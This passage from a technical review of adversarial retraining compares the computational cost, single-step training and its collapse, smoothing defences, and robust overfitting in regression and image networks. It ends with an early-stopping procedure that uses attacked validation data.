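4. Several budgets, both below and above the one used in training. The same M-MMSE network looked almost secure at 0.1 metres but not at 0.2. An error that stays flat as the budget grows may mean that the attack has failed.
5. An attack of a type absent from training. Before its first fine-tuning round, the unpenalised classifier of Dai and colleagues was right on 69.7% of images under the attack it had trained on and 2.1% under StAdv.

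The old perturbations are still a useful check on the fresh ones. If they harm the retrained network more than an attack designed for it does, the fresh attack has failed to find the most harmful perturbations.

None of the five studies meets all these conditions. Manoj and colleagues come close, with fresh iterated attacks at two budgets, but they used no random restarts and reported no figures for clean inputs. All their test attacks also follow the same kind of gradient as the PGD samples used in training. Xu and colleagues reported errors before and after retraining and used many small steps, but all their attacks were versions of BIM with fixed targets.

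## What retraining costs in epochs and computation

PGD's many small steps make it a demanding test, but they also make training against it take more computation. An epoch count includes the passes through the training set but not the computation that produces the perturbed samples. Twenty epochs of retraining can therefore take half as much computation as an original training of 100 epochs, or more than twice as much.

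### Counting gradient passes

A gradient pass is one forward and one backward computation over the whole training set. An ordinary epoch takes one gradient pass. An attack with K steps takes K gradient passes, because every step needs a new gradient at each input.

Fixed-set retraining runs the attack once. If each training input gets one perturbed copy, the combined set is twice the original size, so E epochs take 2E passes and the total is

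K + 2E

In-loop training on perturbed data alone repeats the attack in every epoch and adds one pass to update the weights, for a total of

E(K + 1)

For a ten-step attack and 20 epochs, these come to 10 + 40 = 50 passes and 20 × 11 = 220 passes. The table's figures are for 20 epochs unless it lists another number.

| Procedure | Formula | One-step attack | Ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training, 100 epochs | E | 100 | 100 |
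| Fixed-set, clean and perturbed data | K + 2E | 41 | 50 |
| In-loop, perturbed data only | E(K + 1) | 40 | 220 |
| In-loop, clean and perturbed data | E(K + 2) | 60 | 240 |
| In-loop from random weights, 100 epochs, perturbed data only | E(K + 1) | 200 | 1,100 |
| Five fixed-set rounds, keeping all samples | RK + E·R(R + 3)/2 | 405 | 450 |

With a one-step attack, fixed-set retraining and in-loop training on perturbed data take almost the same amount of computation. With a ten-step attack, in-loop training takes much more because it repeats the attack in every epoch.

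The last row covers repeated retraining, in which an engineer attacks the retrained network again, adds the new samples to the stored ones and retrains, for R rounds in all. The training set grows by one copy per round, so five rounds of 20 epochs take twice as much computation as 20 epochs of in-loop training. Discarding the old perturbed samples at each round lowers the total to R(K + 2E) = 250 passes, but the network may then lose its protection against earlier attacks, as the classifiers of Dai and colleagues did.

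Rounds can be much shorter. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes 100 rounds of attack and fine-tuning on a text classifier, each lasting at most 5 epochs. The whole procedure took about two hours on a small dataset. In a trial of 20 rounds, the number of epochs per round made no significant difference.

An attack step takes less computation than a weight update, although the formulas treat them as equal. A weight update requires gradients for the weights and for the signals passing between layers, while an attack step can skip the weight gradients. If a forward pass counts as one unit of work, an update takes about three units and an attack step about two. In-loop training with K attack steps per update should therefore take about (2K + 3)/3 times as long as ordinary training.

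Measured times fit this finer count well. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, fine-tuned an image classifier for 40 epochs. Ordinary fine-tuning took 2.26 hours. Fine-tuning with seven-step PGD took 13.50 hours, or 6.0 times as long, compared with 5.7 times by the finer count and 8 times by the simple one. By the finer count, the 50 and 220 passes in the first example take about as much computation as 47 and 153 ordinary passes.

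Updating fewer weights does little to shorten adversarial retraining. When Zhao and Bagchi trained only the last layer, the time for ordinary fine-tuning fell to 0.71 hours, but the adversarial version still took 11.98 hours. The attack requires gradients through the whole network, even when only a few weights are updated.

Running times can also differ by less than expected from either count. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) compares two forms of adversarial training, each run for 100 epochs on the same face images. One used ten PGD steps and took 3.10 hours, while the other used three to five and took 2.14 hours. By the finer count, the first should have taken at least 1.8 times as long as the second, but it took 1.45 times as long. Loading the images and other fixed work may explain why the measured ratio was lower.

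### The schedules of the five main studies

Only the engine and gaze studies report how many epochs retraining took. For the others, the last column of the table estimates the gradient passes for E epochs. The steering estimate assumes one perturbed copy of each road image.

| Case | Reported retraining epochs | Starting weights | Estimated gradient passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | None | Unclear | 5 + 2E for IT-FGSM, up to 100 + 2E for Opt |
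| Transmission power | None; stops when validation loss stops falling | Not stated | 40 + E |
| Forecasting | None | New | With five-step attacks, 5 + 2E if fixed-set or 7E if in-loop |
| Engine life | 30, after at most 150 of original training | Target network's | 0.3 or 30 |
| Gaze | 3 or 4 with five repeats per batch; 5 or 64 without repeats | Probably new | About 30, 40, 10 and 128 |

The engine study gives the most precise epoch count, 30, but the amount of computation is unclear because Gungor and colleagues did not specify whether those epochs included the clean data. Retraining took about 30 gradient passes over the training data if the clean data was included, but less than a third of one pass if it used only the perturbed samples, which equalled 1% of the training data. In the second case, training the four substitute networks that supplied the samples must have taken far more computation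 than the retraining.

Retraining the gaze networks took as many updates as their original training, which suggests that Xu and colleagues started from new weights. The estimates are twice the number of updates because the loss also uses a prediction for each clean image.

In the transmission power study, Manoj and colleagues chose enough PGD steps to reach the limit of the perturbation budget while keeping computation low. Forty attack steps would add 40% to the computation for 100 epochs of retraining. In the steering study, if Deng and colleagues retrained for 20 epochs, generating the Opt examples could have taken up to 100 passes, compared with 40 for training on them.

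We can compare training schedules for the same network and data by counting gradient passes, but we can't compare computation between these studies that way, because a pass through a large steering network takes far more computation than one through a small power network.

### Continuing from existing weights or starting again

Adversarial retraining should take fewer epochs when it starts from a network's trained weights instead of random weights, because the network already fits the clean data. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned depth-estimation networks for 3 epochs in about a seventh of the time needed for 20 epochs from random weights, but the fine-tuned networks were less robust.

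These 3 epochs and the 30 used by Gungor and colleagues are rare examples of a fixed number of extra epochs for a regression network. Neither example establishes how many epochs are enough, because Gungor and colleagues tried only one number, and Cheng and colleagues changed both the starting weights and the number of epochs in their comparison.

Research on classifiers offers more evidence, though an epoch can involve very little training there too. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) trained a detector of malicious Android apps for one more epoch, using 20, 100 or 250 adversarial samples. That epoch consisted of a single batch of adversarial samples mixed with harmless apps. With 100 samples and a malware share of 30%, the batch would contain about 333 apps, compared with 129,013 in the full dataset.

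Grosse and colleagues attacked each retrained detector afresh and found that the result varied with the number of samples added. For the detector trained with 30% malware, adding 100 samples reduced the misclassification rate from 73% to 67%, but adding 250 raised it to as much as 79%. For the one trained with 50% malware, only adding 250 samples helped, and it lowered the rate from 69% to 68%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the paper elsewhere gives a rate of 63%, not 73%, for an undefended detector with the same design and the same 30% malware share.

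Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, compared the two starting points, but their aim was to create secret variants of an image classifier so that an attack made on the original would fool few of them. They added random noise to the trained weights and retrained until validation accuracy had not risen for five epochs.

Retraining from the noisy weights took 11 to 18 epochs, and training from scratch took 22 to 44. The often-quoted fourfold reduction in epochs comes from one dataset, CIFAR-10, at the lowest noise level. For handwritten digits and traffic signs, training from scratch took roughly twice as many epochs as retraining. The stopping rule used only accuracy on clean images, so these counts don't measure how long a network needs to become robust.

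More recent work on adversarial fine-tuning uses 20 to 40 epochs. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) reports that 20 epochs on the original training data made five pretrained classifiers more robust to an attacker who may change some images more than others. Zhao and Bagchi used 40 epochs, but started from weights already adversarially trained on another dataset. The hours they report exclude that earlier training, which an ordinary target network would not have had.

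In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) started from ordinary pretrained classifiers. They used one epoch to find the 5% of weights with the largest gradients on adversarial examples, then trained only those weights for 40 epochs. This made one network, ViT-B, more robust to all four test attacks than updating every weight did. On two other networks, the results came close to those from updating every weight.

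The method saves memory but not computation, because the backward pass still computes every gradient. It could help an engineer whose depth-estimation network barely fits on a graphics card, but memory is not an obstacle for the small power networks.

### Training with a single-step attack

The simplest way to reduce the computation in-loop training needs is to replace PGD with FGSM, which cuts twenty epochs from 220 gradient passes to 40. However, FGSM training can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, which differs from the gradual overfitting that long training can cause. *SORA* describes how robustness to multi-step attacks such as PGD falls to zero within a few epochs, while robustness to FGSM rises quickly.

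A simple curve shows how both can happen at once. Suppose the error of a regression network along the direction that FGSM chooses is

error = h · sin(πt)

where t is the fraction of the budget used. FGSM jumps straight to t = 1, where the error is zero. An attack with steps of a quarter of the budget reaches t = 0.5, where the error is h. Training on FGSM samples never visits that point, so h can grow without raising the training loss.

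Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, observed this failure in CIFAR-10 classifiers. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. In a second run with more frequent checks, most of the fall occurred within 75 batches. Accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80% during the collapse, so monitoring clean error alone would not have revealed the failure.

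Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a robust average of recent weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Minimizing the loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back to the robust ones. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes the collapse to the attack instead, because a single step restricts the directions of the perturbations, while the repeated steps of PGD may find more coherent ones. The two explanations are compatible, since the restricted attack leaves the loss flat.

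Pan's remedy keeps a running average of the weights and tests the network with PGD on validation images after every epoch. If that accuracy drops more than 8 points below its best value, training resets the weights to the average. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under strong attacks, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later and led to 7.9%.

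The reset works only if the average is still robust. Resetting failed with plain FGSM training, so Pan combined it with a loss that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. This method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without resets and in none of four runs with them, although Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. One of the collapses without resets did not show up on the validation images.

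Fine-tuning seems safer than training from scratch. Zhao and Bagchi saw no collapse with FGSM at budgets of 4 and 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. At these budgets, FGSM gave on average 0.39 and 1.39 percentage points less robustness than PGD, respectively, and took a quarter of the time. When all weights could change, collapse occurred at larger budgets and was severe at 16. When only the last layer could change, training remained stable even at 32. Adding a penalty designed to prevent collapse took 51% more time and did not improve average robustness.

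Their robust starting weights probably contributed to this stability, so the result may not carry over to a regression network that has had only ordinary training. The small networks of Nguyen and Raff are more encouraging, because FGSM and PGD raised their errors by nearly the same amount, which suggests that the curve described above was slight. Training can change that, so the engineer still needs to check. Running a ten-step attack once per epoch on a validation set one-fiftieth the size of the training set takes 0.2 gradient passes per epoch, or 4 over 20 epochs.

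### How far cheap adversarial training has come

Single-step methods now come close to PGD training on standard image classification tasks. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty training methods, using the same network and data for each and training for 100 epochs. The table gives training time and accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The last row comes from Pan's later study, which used the same protocol but reports no separate time for Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes.

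| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Hours | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.3 | 1.93 | 17.0 | 7.94 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5 | 1.95 | 19.8 | 7.94 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.3 | 0.55 | 14.9 | 2.25 |
| Free adversarial training | 44.3 | 0.55 | 13.5 | 2.30 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.6 | 0.51 | 18.7 | 2.78 |
| Gradient alignment | 48.0 | 1.56 | 17.9 | 9.98 |
| LIET | 50.0 | 0.72 | 19.9 | 3.18 |
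| Pan's method with resets | 50.5 | 1.05 | 20.5 | – |

All these networks trained for 100 epochs, but the slowest took almost four times as long as the fastest on CIFAR-10 and more than four times as long on Tiny-ImageNet. FGSM-RS-CS, which starts from a random point and smooths the course of training, was the fastest on CIFAR-10. LIET, which removes label information from the perturbations, took well under half as long as PGD with averaged weights and reached nearly the same accuracy.

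Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD. The single-step methods used averaged weights, so the fair comparison is with PGD with averaged weights, in the second row. Averaging alone raised PGD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6 points and added about one minute of training. Compared with this version of PGD, the single-step methods in the original benchmark were slightly behind on CIFAR-10, and LIET was slightly ahead on Tiny-ImageNet.

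Plain FGSM scores surprisingly well for a method that collapses. Pan and Yao kept the weights from whichever epoch had the best accuracy under PGD on validation images, so its score probably comes from before the collapse. Some other methods were unstable even when weights were chosen this way. ELLE's accuracy, for example, had a standard deviation of 25 points across three CIFAR-10 runs.

Faster methods can also need more memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, a method that stores perturbations from earlier epochs needed 18.6 gigabytes, compared with 4.6 for plain FGSM. The ranking of methods depends on the attack used to test them. On CIFAR-10, LIET was more accurate than PGD with averaged weights under a 50-step PGD attack (56.0% against 54.2%), but slightly less accurate under AutoAttack.

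The benchmark contains no regression task. The saving in gradient passes applies to any network, but it is untested whether a regression network would keep as much of its robustness. Weight averaging looks like the easiest technique to try first because it needs no extra gradients and doesn't use classes.

### Penalising unstable predictions

Some defences avoid generating attacks during training altogether. Nguyen and Raff add a penalty to the loss whenever a small random change to an input changes the prediction too much:

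(y − f(x))² + λ · average over random Δ of [(f(x) − f(x + Δ))², counted only if |f(x) − f(x + Δ)| > |y − y′|]

Here y′ is the correct value for the nearest other training input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The random changes stay within a radius proportional to the distance to that neighbour. If the most similar house in the data costs $2,000 more, the predicted price can change by up to $2,000 without penalty. This allowance is an estimate of how strongly the network should respond to its inputs at each point.

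The method avoids attacks but still takes a lot of computation. Nguyen and Raff estimate the average from 100 random samples per training point. If training draws new samples in every epoch and computes gradients through all of them, E epochs take about 101E gradient passes, or 2,020 for 20 epochs. That is about nine times as many as in-loop training with ten-step PGD. However, a graphics card can process the random samples in parallel, whereas PGD steps must run one after another.

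The amount of computation hardly mattered in these experiments, because each network had a single hidden layer no wider than its input. The network for Boston house prices had 13 hidden units, and the dataset had 506 cases. Nguyen and Raff give no epoch count. They chose the settings that gave the lowest error under PGD, so their method still needed attacks to select the final network. Each setting they tried also required another training run.

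The table gives mean squared errors, averaged over six training runs. The attacker knew the defended network's weights, so these are fresh attacks.

| Predicted quantity | Clean, before → after | Under PGD, before → after | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 14.7 → 14.8 | 48.9 → 25.0 | 0.70 |
| Position of a CT image in the body | 94 → 145 | 522 → 321 | 0.47 |
| Wear of a ship's compressor | 0.0003 → 0.0003 | 0.0173 → 0.0118 | 0.32 |
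| Risk score of a program | 0.067 → 0.062 | 0.322 → 0.251 | 0.28 |
| Wear of a ship's turbine | 0.0001 → 0.0002 | 0.0132 → 0.0127 | 0.04 |

The Boston result is the best of these. On the turbine data, the improvement is much smaller than the variation between training runs. On the CT images, the penalty removed nearly half the added error but raised the clean error by 54%.

Gradient regularisation takes less computation. It penalises the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input, so it needs no random samples, though it requires differentiating a gradient. It did better on the program risk scores, where it lowered the error under PGD to 0.157, a recovered share of 0.65. On Boston, it lowered the error only to 37.3.

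Changing the loss function requires no extra gradient passes. Nguyen and Raff tried the pseudo-Huber loss, which grows more slowly than squared error when a prediction is far off and so gives outliers less influence. On the murder data, it did nearly as well as the stability penalty. Its error under PGD was 354, compared with 287 for the penalty, again mostly because it fit the clean data better. On Boston, where outliers seem to have mattered less, it lowered the error only to 43.6.

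### Smoothing at prediction time

Randomized smoothing leaves the trained network as it is and moves the computation to the moment of prediction. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) defines the smoothed regression model as

g(x) = average of f(x + noise)

where the noise is usually Gaussian. No formula gives this average for a neural network, so the operator adds random noise to N copies of the input and averages the N predictions. A small perturbation barely changes the overall distribution of the noisy copies, which limits how far it can move the result. This makes it possible to calculate a certificate, a guarantee that covers every perturbation up to a certain size. Tests with PGD can only show that one particular search found nothing worse.

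Certificates are harder to obtain for regression than for classification. In classification, each noisy copy of the input adds only one vote for a class, but a regression output has no upper limit, so a single extreme prediction can shift an ordinary average by any amount. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a trimmed average, which discards a share of the most extreme predictions before averaging the rest. The setting α controls the trimming, and so the balance between the strength of the guarantee and the usefulness of the predictions. The paper tests the method on networks that estimate a camera's position from an image.

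*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) obtains stronger guarantees by also using the gradient of the smoothed model. On a task that predicts how far a handwritten digit has been rotated, its certificates were significantly tighter than those from α-smoothing. The guarantee covers how far an attack can move the prediction, but not whether the original prediction was right, so a smoothed network still needs a separate test of its clean error.

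Smoothing suits a network that makes few predictions or is too large to retrain. In a network that runs constantly, smoothing soon takes more computation than retraining. Suppose a car's steering network handles 20 frames per second and averages its predictions over 100 noisy copies of each, which adds 99 forward passes per frame. In-loop retraining on the 33,805 Udacity images, with ten attack steps and 20 epochs, takes about as much computation as 15.6 million forward passes. Smoothing would add that much in a little over two hours of driving, and it would do so in every car, whereas the manufacturer needs to retrain the network only once.

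## Why more epochs can reduce robustness

Extra epochs of adversarial training can leave the network less robust. After a certain point, the error on perturbed training samples keeps falling while the error on perturbed test samples starts to rise. Researchers call this robust overfitting. It develops gradually and occurs even when training uses a strong multi-step attack, unlike the sudden collapse that FGSM training can cause. The clean error may hardly change in the meantime, so it is a poor warning sign.

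### Robust overfitting in image classifiers

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained image classifiers in-loop with PGD. On CIFAR-10, they reduced the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. The classifier got 43.2% of attacked test images wrong shortly after the first reduction and 51.4% wrong by the end of training, although its loss on attacked training images had continued to fall. The same happened on other datasets.

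| Dataset | Budget per pixel | Lowest error under attack (%) | Error at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

The usual remedies for overfitting helped less than stopping early. With a smaller network on CIFAR-10, penalties on large weights and two kinds of data augmentation gave final errors of 48.8% to 55.2%, compared with 46.9% for stopping early. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using 1,000 images held out of training, and the test error there was within 0.2 percentage points of the lowest at any epoch. Larger networks were more robust, but they also got worse with long training.

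More training data can almost remove this loss of robustness. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers for 400 epochs. Without extra images, the best epoch was the 86th, and accuracy under 40-step PGD then fell from 55.2% to 46.2%. Averaging the networks' weights did not prevent this decline on its own. With 20 million images from a generative model, the best epoch was the 370th and accuracy did not fall afterwards. Extending training to 2,400 epochs raised accuracy under the same attack from about 65% to 68.4%.

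Each epoch in these runs still contained only 50,000 images, 80% of them generated. Over 400 epochs, the network trained on each generated image less than once on average, so it had little chance to memorise it. An engineer who can easily simulate new training data, as for power allocation, could try the same remedy, but real histories of failed engines are much harder to obtain.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls robust overfitting a central failure mode of adversarial training, which early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve. Early stopping may also reduce clean accuracy somewhat, because longer training improves it, according to *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021). But when Wang and colleagues trained classifiers without generated images, clean accuracy fell from 84.4% to 82.2% after the best epoch.

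### Fitting noisy labels exactly

The measurements above all come from classifiers. For regression, Peng and Yang prove that a model can lose robustness simply by fitting its training data too closely. They assume that each of the n training labels is

y = g(x) + ξ

where g is the true function and ξ is random noise, the part of y that the inputs do not determine. Each input has d features between 0 and 1, and the inputs are spread fairly evenly. The function g belongs to a class with smoothness β, where a larger β means a smoother function. The attacker leaves the training data alone but can move any later input by up to a distance r.

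A number δ measures how closely the model f fits its data: |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ| ≤ δ at every training point, so δ = 0 is an exact fit. The main theorem gives the lowest worst-case adversarial risk that any such model can guarantee. Up to constant factors, it is

r^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)) + A

where A is the average over inputs x of

E[ the largest (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊² among training points within r of x ]

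The subscript + replaces negative values of |ξᵢ| − δ with zero. The first two terms are the limit that applies to every model, however loosely it fits. The term A is the extra error that comes from a close fit. A model that passes through a noisy label yᵢ is wrong by ξᵢ at that point, and an attacker can move any nearby input there.

For an exact fit, A depends on n·r^d, which is roughly the number of training points within the attacker's reach. While this number is small, A is proportional to it. Once it reaches about one, the risk no longer shrinks towards zero as the data set grows. Well above that, the risk grows like log(n·r^d), and a model that always predicts zero eventually has a better guarantee. A looser fit, with δ at least a certain multiple of √(log n), avoids this penalty because A is then no larger than the second term.

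More data can therefore harm a model that fits its training data exactly. In one of Peng and Yang's simulations, with r = 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 points lowered the attacked error of an ordinary smoothing method from 0.191 to 0.121, but raised it from 1.233 to 2.246 for a method that passes through every point. Generated images could still help the classifiers because the theorem concerns models that fit all their data, and the classifiers fitted their training images less closely as the number of images grew.

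They also trained a neural network on 300 cars to predict fuel economy from weight and horsepower. Over 100 random splits of the data, its median clean error was lowest at epoch 30, and its attacked error was lowest at epoch 20. From epoch 30 to epoch 1,000, the clean error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while the attacked error at r = 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042.

The rise was less pronounced with all seven features, as the theory predicts. With two features, the attacker's range covers up to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the input space, which would contain 12 of the 300 cars if they were evenly spread. With seven features, it covers about 0.001%, and the expected number of cars is 0.004.

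The penalty in the theorem comes entirely from noise. It should be small for power allocation, where the labels come from an optimiser and contain almost no noise. However, exact fitting can reduce robustness even on noiseless data. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) cites an earlier result showing this for linear models with many features.

### Training time in a very wide network

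Hou and colleagues follow the risk during training, for a network so wide that each weight barely moves. The output is then almost a linear function of the weights, and a fixed function K, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), describes the training. K(x, x′) measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the prediction at x. If the network starts with an output of zero, its prediction after training time t is

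fₜ(x) = K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · (I − e^(−t·K(X, X)/n)) · y

where X and y contain all the training inputs and labels, and I is the identity matrix. Training time is roughly the number of gradient steps multiplied by their size.

The eigenvectors of the matrix K(X, X) split the labels into patterns, each with an eigenvalue λ. By time t, the network has learned a share 1 − e^(−tλ/n) of each pattern. With n = 100 and t = 20, it has learned 86% of a pattern with λ = 10 but only 2% of one with λ = 0.1. Smooth patterns tend to have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. Fitting the noise exactly also requires learning the patterns with small eigenvalues, which takes much longer.

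Stopping in between gives the best possible guarantee. For true functions with smoothness s above d/2, Hou and colleagues prove that a network stopped at

t* = n^((d + 1)/(2s + d))

has an adversarial risk of order n^(−2s/(2s + d)) + r^(2·min(1, s)), which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. If training continues until the network fits every noisy label, the risk is at least a constant times log(n·r^d), provided that the number of training points within the attacker's reach keeps growing with n. The same bound already holds at any finite time above n^(6/d + 1).

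These two times can be far apart. For n = 1,000, d = 2 and s = 1.5, t* is about 63, while the second threshold is 10¹². The theorems don't establish where between them robustness starts to decline. An engineer also wouldn't know s, so the formula for t* can't replace measurement. The formula doesn't contain r, and the same t* is optimal for the clean error up to a constant factor, so the theory doesn't explain why the fuel-economy network's attacked error reached its minimum ten epochs before its clean error did.

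In experiments with the formula for fₜ, the error under attack fell and then rose on all three datasets. The rise was steep for a task with one input feature, but the error levelled off for a simulated task with five features and for data on diabetes patients with ten features. Randomized smoothing with a trimmed average kept the error stable in the one-feature task but performed poorly on the other two, so it isn't a reliable substitute for stopping early.

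### Whether the theory covers adversarial training

The theorems of Hou and colleagues cover only ordinary training on clean data. The theorem of Peng and Yang applies to any model that fits its clean training labels closely, regardless of how it was trained. This includes adversarially retrained networks that fit those labels closely, but the theorem does not establish whether retraining will produce such a fit. Both papers give guarantees over whole classes of smooth functions, up to unknown constants, so neither gives a number of epochs for a particular network.

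In *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, Fu and Wang (2023) analyse in-loop adversarial training for very wide networks with squared error. Their formula resembles the one for ordinary training, except that the network learns faster from the training points where the attack does the most damage. After unlimited training, this difference disappears and the network reaches the same final state as one trained ordinarily, so it loses its protection against the attack. Stopping early preserves some of that protection.

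This conclusion assumes small perturbations and depends on how Fu and Wang model the attack. Their attack starts at the training input and follows the gradient of the squared error, so it fades as the network fits its data. PGD with a random start need not fade. In the two-weight example, it still produced an error of 0.5 in a network that fitted its data exactly. Practical adversarial training may therefore keep more of its protection than this theory predicts.

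Zhang and Li (2023) reach a related result in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, for regression with a fixed kernel and very small attacks. In the cases they examine, adversarial training without a penalty on complicated functions can give a larger clean error and steeper changes in predictions than ordinary training. With a suitable penalty, it does better than ordinary training on both measures. Early stopping works much like such a penalty.

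Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that some regression networks have zero error on all perturbed training inputs and still achieve nearly the best possible clean error. The proof requires an attack radius less than a sixth of the smallest distance between two training inputs, and a further limit that depends on the sample size n. The networks output the noisy label in a tiny box around each training input and follow a good approximation of the true function elsewhere. The paper proves only that such networks exist, and leaves open whether any training method would find one.

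### Stopping on attacked validation data

Since no theorem supplies the right epoch, an engineer has to find it by measurement:

1. Set aside validation data before retraining. Keep all the records of one engine or one drive on the same side of the split, because near-copies in both sets would hide overfitting.
2. After every few epochs, measure the clean error on the validation data. Then attack the current weights with a multi-step attack and measure the error again.
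3. Save the weights at each check, with both errors.
4. Stop when the attacked error has not improved for a chosen number of checks.
5. Go back to the saved weights with the lowest attacked error among those whose clean error is acceptable.
6. Test those weights once on separate test data, with a stronger attack.

Step 2 requires new perturbations at every check. If the same stored set is reused, as Manoj and colleagues apparently did to decide when to stop training, the error on that set can keep falling while the error under fresh attacks rises. With a small validation set, generating fresh attacks adds little computation to each epoch.

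The next table uses invented numbers for an engine-life network trained in-loop from new weights. Errors are RMSE in cycles. The undefended network's error is 15 on clean data and 90 under attack.

| Epoch | Attacked error, training data | Clean error, validation data | Attacked error, validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61 | 24 | 64 |
| 20 | 46 | 20 | 51 |
| 30 | 37 | 18 | **45** |
| 40 | 30 | 17 | 48 |
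| 50 | 24 | **16.5** | 53 |
| 60 | 19 | 17 | 59 |

The attacked error is lowest at epoch 30 and the clean error at epoch 50. Choosing epoch 50 would lower the clean error by 1.5 cycles but raise the attacked error by 8 cycles, reducing the recovered share from 0.60 to (90 − 53) ÷ (90 − 15) = 0.49. The training error is still falling at epoch 60, so it does not show this loss of robustness.

The best number of epochs also depends on how common attacks are. If 5% of samples are attacked, the overall RMSE is √(0.95 × clean error² + 0.05 × attacked error²), which is 20.2 at epoch 30, 19.7 at epoch 40 and 20.0 at epoch 50. In this case, epoch 40 is slightly better than either minimum. An operator who fears a deliberate attack on an engine close to failure still has reason to prefer epoch 30.

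When retraining starts from the target network's weights, the clean error may be lowest before the first epoch. Choosing weights by clean error alone would then return the undefended network.

Stopping too soon is also a risk. In the CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, the error under attack was lowest just after epoch 100, when the size of the weight updates was first reduced. A rule that ends training soon after progress stalls could have stopped the run before then. Running the whole planned schedule and choosing among the saved weights afterwards avoids this mistake, though some of the epochs will be unnecessary.
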